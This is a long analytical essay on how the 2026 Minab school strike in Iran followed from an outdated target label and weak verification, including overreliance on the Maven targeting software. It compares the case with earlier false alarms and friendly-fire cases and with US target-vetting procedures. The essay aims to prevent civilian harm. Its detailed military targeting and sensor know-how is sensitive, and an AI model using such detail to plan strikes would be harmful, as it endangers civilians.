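Ghanem accepts that machines must sometimes act faster than people can approve, and proposes that an accountable person define in advance what the machines may do alone. Those actions must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. Blocking a suspicious login meets that condition, but a strike never does. Under Ghanem's rule, strikes should wait for approval, and a machine shouldn't have the option to strike when there is no time to wait.

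Gaube and colleagues treat real-time review, longer-term monitoring of the system and enforcement of rules as separate layers that depend on each other. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The operators in Santoro's proposal could be in that position, since they can hardly notice that the system has begun to propose the wrong buildings unless somebody regularly checks what those buildings are. A better design would build the second channel into the procedure, so that the software can't submit a proposal for approval until an analyst who hasn't seen the label has recorded what is at the site.

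## Which checks failed before the Minab school strike?

As far as press accounts show, the checks before the Minab strike failed in two ways. Some relied on the same outdated record that was used to select the target, so they could only confirm the selection. Others found signs of the problem, but the people who approved the strike never received them or went ahead anyway. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so much of this account rests on anonymous officials' statements to reporters.

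On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was about 74 meters from the nearest building targeted in the compound, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school*.

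The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. The preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command (Centcom) had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and that the data labeled the school building itself as a military target. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, attributes this account to people briefed on the findings.

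### The building changed but the label didn't

In a satellite image from October 2013, the building is inside the compound, which has guard posts along its outer wall. By October 2016, new walls separated the building from the base, it had three gates of its own, and the nearby guard posts were gone. Amnesty International found paintwork typical of local schools in images from 2017 and 2018, and people outside the entrances in two images taken on school days between 2023 and 2025. Bloomberg's reporters saw a soccer pitch and play markings in an image from 2018. Investigators date the walls anywhere from 2013 to 2017, probably because they used different images, and Amnesty International couldn't establish when the school opened.

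The walls alone would have been weak evidence of a school, since the military compound also gained new walls and gates before the war. The play markings were much better evidence because naval headquarters rarely have them.

Once a building is in the target database, it may go without another review until the military considers a strike, a former senior defense official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

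In 2019, one analyst examining possible targets in Iran did notice that the site had changed, and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and nobody passed the remark to commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The New York Times had already reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The analyst had questioned the label, as a good second look should, but had no channel for passing that doubt to the people who would choose the targets.

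Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. Nobody has said publicly what the analysts looked at. They had a real chance of finding the mistake if they had images from 2018 or later, but repeated reviews would not have revealed it if they only confirmed that a building still stood at the coordinates.

Targeting officials reportedly used pictures that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and play markings had already appeared by then, so the pictures may have shown a school, depending on their exact date and how sharp they were. The error may therefore have been easier to catch than the one in the barracks example, because a careful reviewer who hadn't seen the military label could have found it in the existing file.

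People familiar with the operation gave the Washington Post a different account of the label, according to Newser. They said the records listed the building as a factory, and that somebody may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. If so, a newer date on the entry wouldn't have fixed the error, but a new picture of the site still could have.

### The checks before launch

The table lists the checks that officials and former officers have described, including some that may not have taken place.

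| Check | What it drew on | Could it have exposed the error? | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's review in 2019 | Imagery of the site | Yes | The analyst noted the changes in an unconnected tool |
| Later reviews | Unknown | Yes, with imagery from 2018 or later | Nobody updated the database |
| Warnings about old intelligence | The age of the information | No, but they showed that targets needed another look | Commanders bypassed them |
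| Preparation in Maven | The database label and other inputs | Only if someone, or the software, compared the label with other evidence | The site became a recommended target |
| Comparison with the no-strike list | The same database as the target list | Probably not | Unknown |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | The target file and any imagery the reviewers requested | Yes, if they compared old and new images | Unknown |
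| Optional target vetting | New imagery and disagreements among analysts | Yes | Unknown |
| Civilian-harm review | A study of the civilian surroundings | Quite possibly | It didn't take place |

CNN reported, in an account carried by KEYT, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. Analysts couldn't update everything in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

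A warning that an entry is old can help staff identify which sites to re-check, but it can't show that a building has become a school. If CNN's account is right, this check worked, and the commanders decided to proceed despite the uncertainty.

A quick comparison of old and new images looks feasible for old entries near civilian buildings. The staff could have checked the first day's list this way without updating every record on Iran. A full update can take much longer. In 2017 the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical information alone took more than a year. If comparing two images takes half an hour, a thousand sites would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant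 commands. This estimate leaves out the time needed to obtain new images, and nobody has said how early the final list was ready.

### What the staff expected Maven to do

The site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old label, along with other possible targets, and the system's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalize targets. In past wars, staffs spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how well each served the operation's aims. This time, much of that work took several minutes in Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

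Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government remained primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do.

This misunderstanding could do a lot of damage even without a software fault. If Maven had no way to detect an outdated label, it would have shown no warning whether the label was current or outdated. The absence of a warning would then have had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed a reviewer's confidence in the label. A reviewer who found it reassuring would have made an omission error, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did.

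People have also assumed that other people had verified a target. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners, assuming the CIA had verified the site, ordered a strike that killed three Chinese citizens.

### Reviews that may not have happened

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. They said anyone who had identified the building as a school would have had it removed from the list. But if the file describes the building as a "naval facility", a lawyer has to assess it as one. Legal review could have helped only if the lawyer asked how recent that description was or had other information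 about the building.

Checking targets against the no-strike list has a similar weakness. Centcom's target list and the list of protected sites are supposed to be separate safeguards, yet the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes the old MIDB system as the national database for both. If MIDB listed the school as a naval facility, the no-strike list probably didn't include it, in which case comparing the two lists would not have revealed the error.

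Human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. According to Albergotti's sources, a reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for computer-vision software to look for changes between satellite images. It's unclear whether anyone did. The software could have been a useful check on the human record, but a person had to become suspicious first, and a reviewer with only the outdated information had little reason to be.

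Target vetting, the optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, might have supplied that reason. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it would be "unthinkable" for strikes planned for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did review targets before the war, but whether it started the formal vetting process remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If vetting did take place, its value depended on whether the vetters saw new images or the 2019 remark. Without either, they would only have reviewed the old entry again.

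### The civilian-harm team

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the teams that help commanders avoid such mistakes. These teams map the civilian presence around a target, estimate who is likely to be there and propose less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. Several of the teams shrank by a combined total of roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Pentagon then refilled "a handful" of the Centcom posts for the Iran campaign, according to Talking Points Memo.

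Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Officials involved in the investigation blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Even a larger team wouldn't have caught the error if nobody had consulted it.

The officials said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. It had a better chance than most of the other checks because the reviewer would have been looking for schools, clinics and homes, rather than for evidence that a building serves the Revolutionary Guard, as a target analyst does. Someone mapping civilian life in the neighborhood would have had a reason to examine the painted walls. But a reviewer who had one day to check a thousand sites, and who worked from the target database, might well have missed the school too.

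### What anyone could have looked up

The strongest evidence that the building was a school came from outside the targeting chain. The school had had an online presence for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a reprinted Reuters investigation. It had posted dozens of photographs of the children and their activities, and it appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Newser. The outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*.

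The website and the listings were independent of the American record, since their information came from the school or from people who knew it, but they were harder to use than they look in hindsight. Reporters searched for them after the attack, already knowing that the building was a school and what it was called. A targeting officer would have started with a set of coordinates and the words "naval facility", and a website helps that officer only if something connects it to the location. Public satellite images don't have this problem, because anyone with the coordinates can open them.

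An automatic search of public maps around each proposed target could have connected the site to the school without relying on someone's curiosity. It would also have produced false alarms, for example where a listing was old or gave the wrong address. Those would be tolerable if a match only paused the strike until someone had checked the site again. A match would need to raise enough doubt to justify that check, not prove that the building was a school.

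### The UN finding and the unpublished report

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in its obligation to take every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that day, which killed 22 people. The mission's report isn't binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

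The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. That denies deliberate killing, but the UN's point was that the military hadn't done enough to find out who was in the building. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

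The investigation began in March under an Air Force general from outside Centcom, who submitted it in April. On May 19, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On July 13, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. On November 22,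 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the government still hadn't named the causes of the strike.

The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that, as of early July, military leaders hadn't ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One source said the review couldn't run alongside the independent investigation. Others said that Centcom had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information.

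### Was it an AI error?

Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation say the causes include overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence, haste and the cuts to civilian-harm teams. The former officers and others who spoke to Albergotti in March blame the human analysts who overlooked the changes in the images and missed the public information or failed to record it. Officials quoted by the Oman Observer that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind proposed targets.

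Bloomberg's sources are probably more reliable about what happened inside Centcom, because they were directly involved in the investigation and spoke once it was nearly complete. Albergotti's article appeared before the investigators had submitted their findings. But every group has an interest in who or what is blamed, since a company could lose contracts and officers might prefer to put some of the blame on a machine.

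Most of these accounts are compatible, because people can rely too much on software even when it doesn't malfunction. If analysts left a wrong label in the database, Maven passed it on, and some of the staff assumed that Maven would have warned them, then Palantir could be right that its program worked as designed, and the investigators could be right that people trusted it too much. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, has warned about overreliance on machine outputs and has also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

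Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have searched the internet or examined the images more thoroughly. Some AI system probably could have, but that isn't evidence that the one Centcom used could have, unless somebody had connected it to those sources and set it to look for contradictions. An AI model that only summarized the target file would have repeated the old label.

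How Maven's AI handled this site is also uncertain. The Oman Observer reported that Anthropic's Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, while The Decoder wrote that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. To answer those questions, investigators would need Maven's records of what it ranked, which inputs it used, and what the reviewers opened before approving the site.

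Maven didn't create the outdated label, so removing Maven wouldn't have corrected it. A slower process might have given someone time to notice the playground, or left the school off a shorter first-day list. The label might also have survived a slow review, as the wrong location did in Belgrade. Nobody has rerun the preparation without Maven, and one strike isn't enough evidence to show which outcome was more likely.

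The evidence about shared sources is stronger. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs, and analysts, lawyers and commanders all had roles in the process. This did not protect the school, because later stages reused an incorrect label from an earlier one. An analyst's remark, satellite images and the school's own website contradicted the label, but that evidence had to reach someone who could stop the strike.

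The case doesn't show how common such errors are. This one became known because so many children died. A strike on an empty warehouse that had been wrongly labeled might never have made the news.

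## How are independent sensors and identification signals built in?

Engineers usually choose a second sensor that detects a different physical effect from the first, and they give its output a separate route to the person who decides. Identification signals instead require the object itself to answer a radio challenge. Most of the accidents described here involved crews that had several such channels. In some cases a channel was broken, and in others the contradicting evidence never reached the person who fired.

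### Heat first, then radar

Nuclear missile warning is the clearest example of independent sensors built into a system. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning rocket motor soon after launch. Some minutes later, ground radars can detect radio waves reflected off the missile itself. The military calls this use of two physical signals dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes it as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different sources must confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike.

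The check works because the two sensors tend to raise false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket motor in an infrared satellite's data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report. An infrared satellite would have had no burning motor to detect.

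Harmless detections were common. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about such events and about changes to the sensors, plus 78 about detections that might have threatened North America.

A second satellite is a weaker check than a radar. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning from the command that runs US nuclear forces. For regional warning, the command gives its satellites the top rating only if two of them can view the whole area from different angles. This helps to locate and classify a missile, but both satellites detect heat, so another hot object might trigger a false warning from both.

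For warning of an attack on North America, infrared and radar coverage each count as "green" once they reach 75 percent of the threat area. If each covers exactly 75 percent and their gaps don't overlap, only half of the area has both.

Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves a few minutes for radar to confirm it. Short-range missiles arrive much sooner, so regional commanders alert their troops on the first report and accept more false alarms. This rule is sensible when the response is to take shelter, but it would be a poor one for deciding whether to bomb a building.

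### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles, according to UPI (2019). Simulated data had entered the live computer system by mistake. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command plane took off. The satellites and radars had detected no attack, and officers who checked them recognized the warning as false. The heat from hundreds of rocket motors would have been hard for the satellites to miss, so within minutes its absence was strong evidence against an attack.

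The next alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command center later received a false warning too.

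Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the circuits, NORAD constantly sent messages with zeros in place of the missile counts, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. GAO later put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of fixing it, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

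Having two kinds of sensor gave no protection by itself here, because the error entered after NORAD had analyzed their data. The separate route to the command posts helped, because the satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to each post, and the displays of that data showed nothing. Officers also noticed that the numbers didn't resemble a plausible attack and differed from post to post. Within minutes, officers at all the posts had concluded that the numbers were wrong.

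That second route did not carry data from the other radars, including those that would detect land-based missiles first. SAC and the Pentagon received that data only through NORAD. When the false display showed land-based missiles, SAC could check directly for heat but depended on NORAD for the radar evidence.

NORAD reproduced the error on June 6 while looking for its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again. SAC then required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Previously, the officer had been instructed to alert them at any indication of an attack. NORAD also installed a display of its own outgoing messages, which its staff previously could not see.

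During the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, radar could provide little independent check on the satellite warning. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet radars showed no missiles, but missiles from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, relying mainly on his distrust of the new system and his belief that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The public account depends heavily on the later recollections of Petrov and a former commander, Yuri Votintsev, rather than on a published inquiry.

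A blank radar screen is therefore evidence against an attack only after an attacking missile should have come into view. Suppose the radar detects 95 percent of the missiles within its view. A blank screen after that point divides the odds of an attack by 20. Before then, it leaves the odds unchanged. A reviewer who reads "no confirmation" needs to know whether the second sensor could have detected a missile yet.

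### Why silence doesn't identify an enemy

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that lets an aircraft show that it is friendly. A ship or missile battery sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft returns a coded reply. The more secure military modes use encryption, so a valid reply in one of them is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Airliners answer the simpler challenge that air traffic controllers use and don't carry the encrypted codes.

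The system can identify friends but not enemies. An enemy aircraft won't return a valid reply, but neither will an airliner that receives a military challenge, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or the wrong code. If the ship's own equipment has failed, no aircraft will seem to reply.

If 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and enemies never answer, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of an enemy. But a silent aircraft is still more likely to be a friend if 98 of the 100 aircraft near a carrier are friendly, because about five friends and two enemies will be silent.

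If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the ship's own equipment is down, the likelihood ratio falls to about 7, and only about one silent aircraft in eight is an enemy. A silent aircraft is more likely to be an enemy during a heavy attack, when a larger share of the objects in the air are hostile, but its silence is evidence only if the equipment works.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

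On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's statements with recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system.

| Evidence | What it indicated | How the crew used it |
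|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | An aircraft climbing steadily | Some of the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship |
| Civil transponder reply | A civilian aircraft | It counted for less than a supposed military reply |
| Military transponder reply | Probably another aircraft, at the airport | An operator attributed it to the airliner |
| Airline timetable | A scheduled flight, which left 27 minutes late | The crew didn't match it to the aircraft |
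| Radio warnings | No answer, perhaps because the pilots didn't realize that the warnings were for them | The silence seemed hostile |

The military IFF reply attributed to Flight 655 shows how a separate channel can mislead. According to Fogarty's inquiry, the operator had probably left the equipment's range setting on Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, as the airliner flew away. The equipment may have correctly picked up a reply from an aircraft at the airport, which the operator mistook for the airliner's.

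After someone announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was an F-14, the other operators expected it to be one. Fogarty thought stress and expectation might have led them to distort the data unconsciously. The radar could still have corrected the mistake, but the ship's large screens didn't display altitude, so the captain relied on spoken reports from people who had already heard the label. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

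### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23, 2003. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path met very broad criteria.

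The battery challenged the Tornado by IFF and got no reply. The battery had no codes loaded for one of the two modes that could have identified the aircraft. The board thought the Tornado didn't reply in the other mode probably because its transponder had lost power without the pilots knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

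The crew was left with only the radar, which supplied both the track and the data behind the "missile" label. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting could therefore have produced useful new evidence, even from the same sensor.

On April 2, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked very poorly, that the batteries had inadequate links to other sensors, and that the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software. The board added that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units could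 have produced millions of encounters, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

Many of the same weaknesses reappeared in the Red Sea on the night of December 21–22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one after the crew ejected and narrowly missed the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's inquiry at length, reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthis.

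The Gettysburg had several ways to recognize the jets, but nearly all were working poorly. Its IFF system was malfunctioning. Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft share their positions, had performed badly for weeks and, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. People on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

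The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over and didn't know about the IFF fault. Because the equipment was out of order, a missing reply was no evidence about the jets. The missile warning instruction that Hayes examines addresses this problem by requiring regional warning stations to immediately report any change in their capability that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes, along with the cause and expected repair time. With a similar notice beside the jets' tracks, the new watch would have known to disregard the missing replies.

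Some evidence did point to friendly aircraft. At about 11:25 p.m., according to the inquiry's timeline, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on an object that others had identified as a missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The staff officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Even an immediate order might have come too late for the second jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. But the inquiry concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

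A second cruiser might not have been an independent check, because two ships that run the same software can fail to identify the same jet. The Navy found that the IFF problem wasn't limited to the Gettysburg, or even to cruisers, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system since the incident.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes people more than equipment, citing too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew had little practice resolving this kind of confusion with the carrier's staff.

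Far less is known about the largest recent case. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members had survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), Congressional Research Service data listed all three as friendly-fire losses by September. No findings on the cause seem to be public, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether IFF failed or someone ignored it.

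### One merged track or several separate readings?

Most modern air defense systems merge what their sensors detect into one track for each object. This usually makes the track more accurate, if the software doesn't count shared data twice. It also lets operators follow a raid, when nobody could watch every radar separately.

The standard formula for the combined error uses the error of each estimate but not the distance between them. Suppose one sensor places a vehicle at a crossroads and another places it 100 meters up the road, each with an error of 10 meters. The merged track puts the vehicle halfway between, where neither sensor detected anything, and still gives an error of about 7 meters. If both sensors had followed the same vehicle, their estimates would typically differ by about 14 meters. A gap of 100 meters almost certainly means that there are two vehicles or that one sensor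 is faulty. Good tracking software checks for such gaps before merging, but if it discards the estimate that doesn't fit without reporting it, the reviewer doesn't learn about the conflict.

A merged label can hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose the odds start even, a radar favors "hostile" by 50 to 1, and a second sensor favors "friendly" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1, so the screen shows 91 percent hostile. Two sensors that each favor "hostile" by about 3.2 to 1 also produce 91 percent. In the first case, somebody should find out which sensor is wrong before anyone fires, but the reviewer sees the same number in both.

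When the readings are kept apart, somebody has to make sure that they all refer to the same object. The Vincennes operator attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner. One recurring fault on the Gettysburg was that IFF didn't correlate with a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft, so a jet could send a valid reply and still appear as unidentified on the merged track.

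A sensible compromise is to merge the position estimates but keep the identity evidence separate. Beside each track, the reviewer would see what each source had reported, when it last had a reading and whether it was working. A serious conflict between sources would pause the engagement if there were time. Strategic Air Command had a similar arrangement in 1980 for submarine-launched missiles, with one display computed from the direct sensor data and another from NORAD's analysis.

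The missile warning network sends the same message over a fast path and a slower, more durable one. The receiving center deletes the second copy so that one reading doesn't look like two.

Separate displays give people more to read and more conflicts to resolve, which is most serious when a missile is a minute away. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts even after everyone knew the data were wrong, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began during it.

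### Checking a target on the ground

For ground targets, the second observation usually comes from another aircraft, a different type of sensor or a person who can see the area. A radar that detects moving vehicles through cloud can direct a drone's camera toward them. When aircraft attack near friendly troops, a trained controller radios the target's location, elevation and description to the pilot. The pilot reads back the critical details, and the two may compare landmarks until they agree on what they are looking at.

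Detecting two physical effects helps less in identifying a building's use than in missile warning. Heat followed by a radar track is good evidence of a missile because a missile produces both. Whether a building is a barracks depends on who uses it, and a radar or an infrared camera may not distinguish soldiers from patients. Filming the building again at another time of day, even with the same type of camera, may help more.

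A controller on the ground isn't always an independent observer. US doctrine allows controllers to direct some attacks without seeing the target, using information from a scout or another sensor. Many controllers can also watch the aircraft's video on a portable receiver. This makes it easier for the pilot and the controller to agree on which building is the target, but both may then be relying on one camera.

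Verification channels may also share position data. In December 2001, an American controller in Afghanistan replaced the battery in a satellite navigation receiver, which restarted with its own position in place of the target's. The bomb sent to those coordinates killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies, the Washington Post reported in 2002. Having the pilot read the coordinates back can catch a misheard digit, but here the pilot would have correctly repeated the wrong location. Comparing the target's coordinates with the controller's own would have exposed the error.

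A truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers about 167 meters in ten seconds. If two sensors' clocks are ten seconds apart, the software could attach one truck's label to another truck in the same convoy. An error in a shared map can also send two aircraft to the same wrong building.

The hardest thing to avoid sharing is the cue, meaning the information from the first sensor about where to look and what to look for. The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people, shows how a shared cue can lead to a mistaken strike. According to the US military's investigation, the crew of an AC-130 gunship had coordinates for a building that the Taliban had captured. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a possible threat, its sensors pointed to an open field instead. The crew looked nearby for a large building that fitted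 the description they had received, and settled on the hospital. The controller on the ground couldn't see the hospital and confirmed only that the description was right.

When the gunship over Kunduz returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led its sensors to the correct building. This was independent evidence that the crew had chosen the wrong one, but they kept to their choice. A second crew can guard against this error by listing every nearby building that fits the description before choosing one. In Kunduz, that list would probably have included both the hospital and the intended target, and the crew would have had to ask which one the controller meant.

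## How are independent records and reviewers built in?

Militaries build in records and reviewers mostly through procedures. Staffs ask other agencies to vote on a target, keep lists of protected sites, and assign people to look for civilians or argue against a strike. Records and people can often establish what a building is used for better than another radar or camera can. But the main American procedures store their results in the target database, and several also start with the data in it, so a separate office may not be using separate evidence.

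| Check | Who does it | What they read | Required? | What it shares with the target database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | Four intelligence agencies | The target's folder and their own intelligence | No | The label, and often the reports behind it |
| No-strike list | The regional command, with the DIA | Database records and outside nominations | Yes | The database itself |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained analysts | Images of the target's surroundings | Yes | The target's identity and location |
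| Civilian-harm review | Specialists at the command | Evidence of who lives and works nearby | No | Any civilian sites the team takes from the no-strike list |
| Red team | People assigned to challenge the case | Usually the target's folder | Not for every strike | Usually everything |
| Public maps and listings | No fixed office | Maps, websites and directories | No | Usually only the coordinates |

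### Target vetting

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a command that wants a target vetted sends a request to the CIA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies normally have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command justifies the urgency. A request should cover about 20 targets, so vetting the thousand targets of the first day in Iran would have taken about 50 requests. Commanders may skip vetting, but the instruction advises against it.

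The agencies review nine elements of the file, including the target's location, its function and the sources behind the claim. Each agency then agrees, agrees with comments, disagrees or abstains. It is supposed to base its vote only on its own kind of intelligence, and must abstain if it has no relevant expertise or no intelligence to check the claim with. An NSA analyst who has only read the DIA's report therefore shouldn't add a second "yes". If an agency doesn't answer, the command can't record that as an abstention and has to tell the commander that the vote is missing.

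Even so, two votes can rest on one source. Suppose the CIA holds the informant's eight-year-old report describing the building as a barracks, and the DIA wrote the database entry from that report. Both agencies might agree with the label. The NSA has no intercepts and abstains. The only separate evidence would come from the NGA, if its analyst looked at a recent image.

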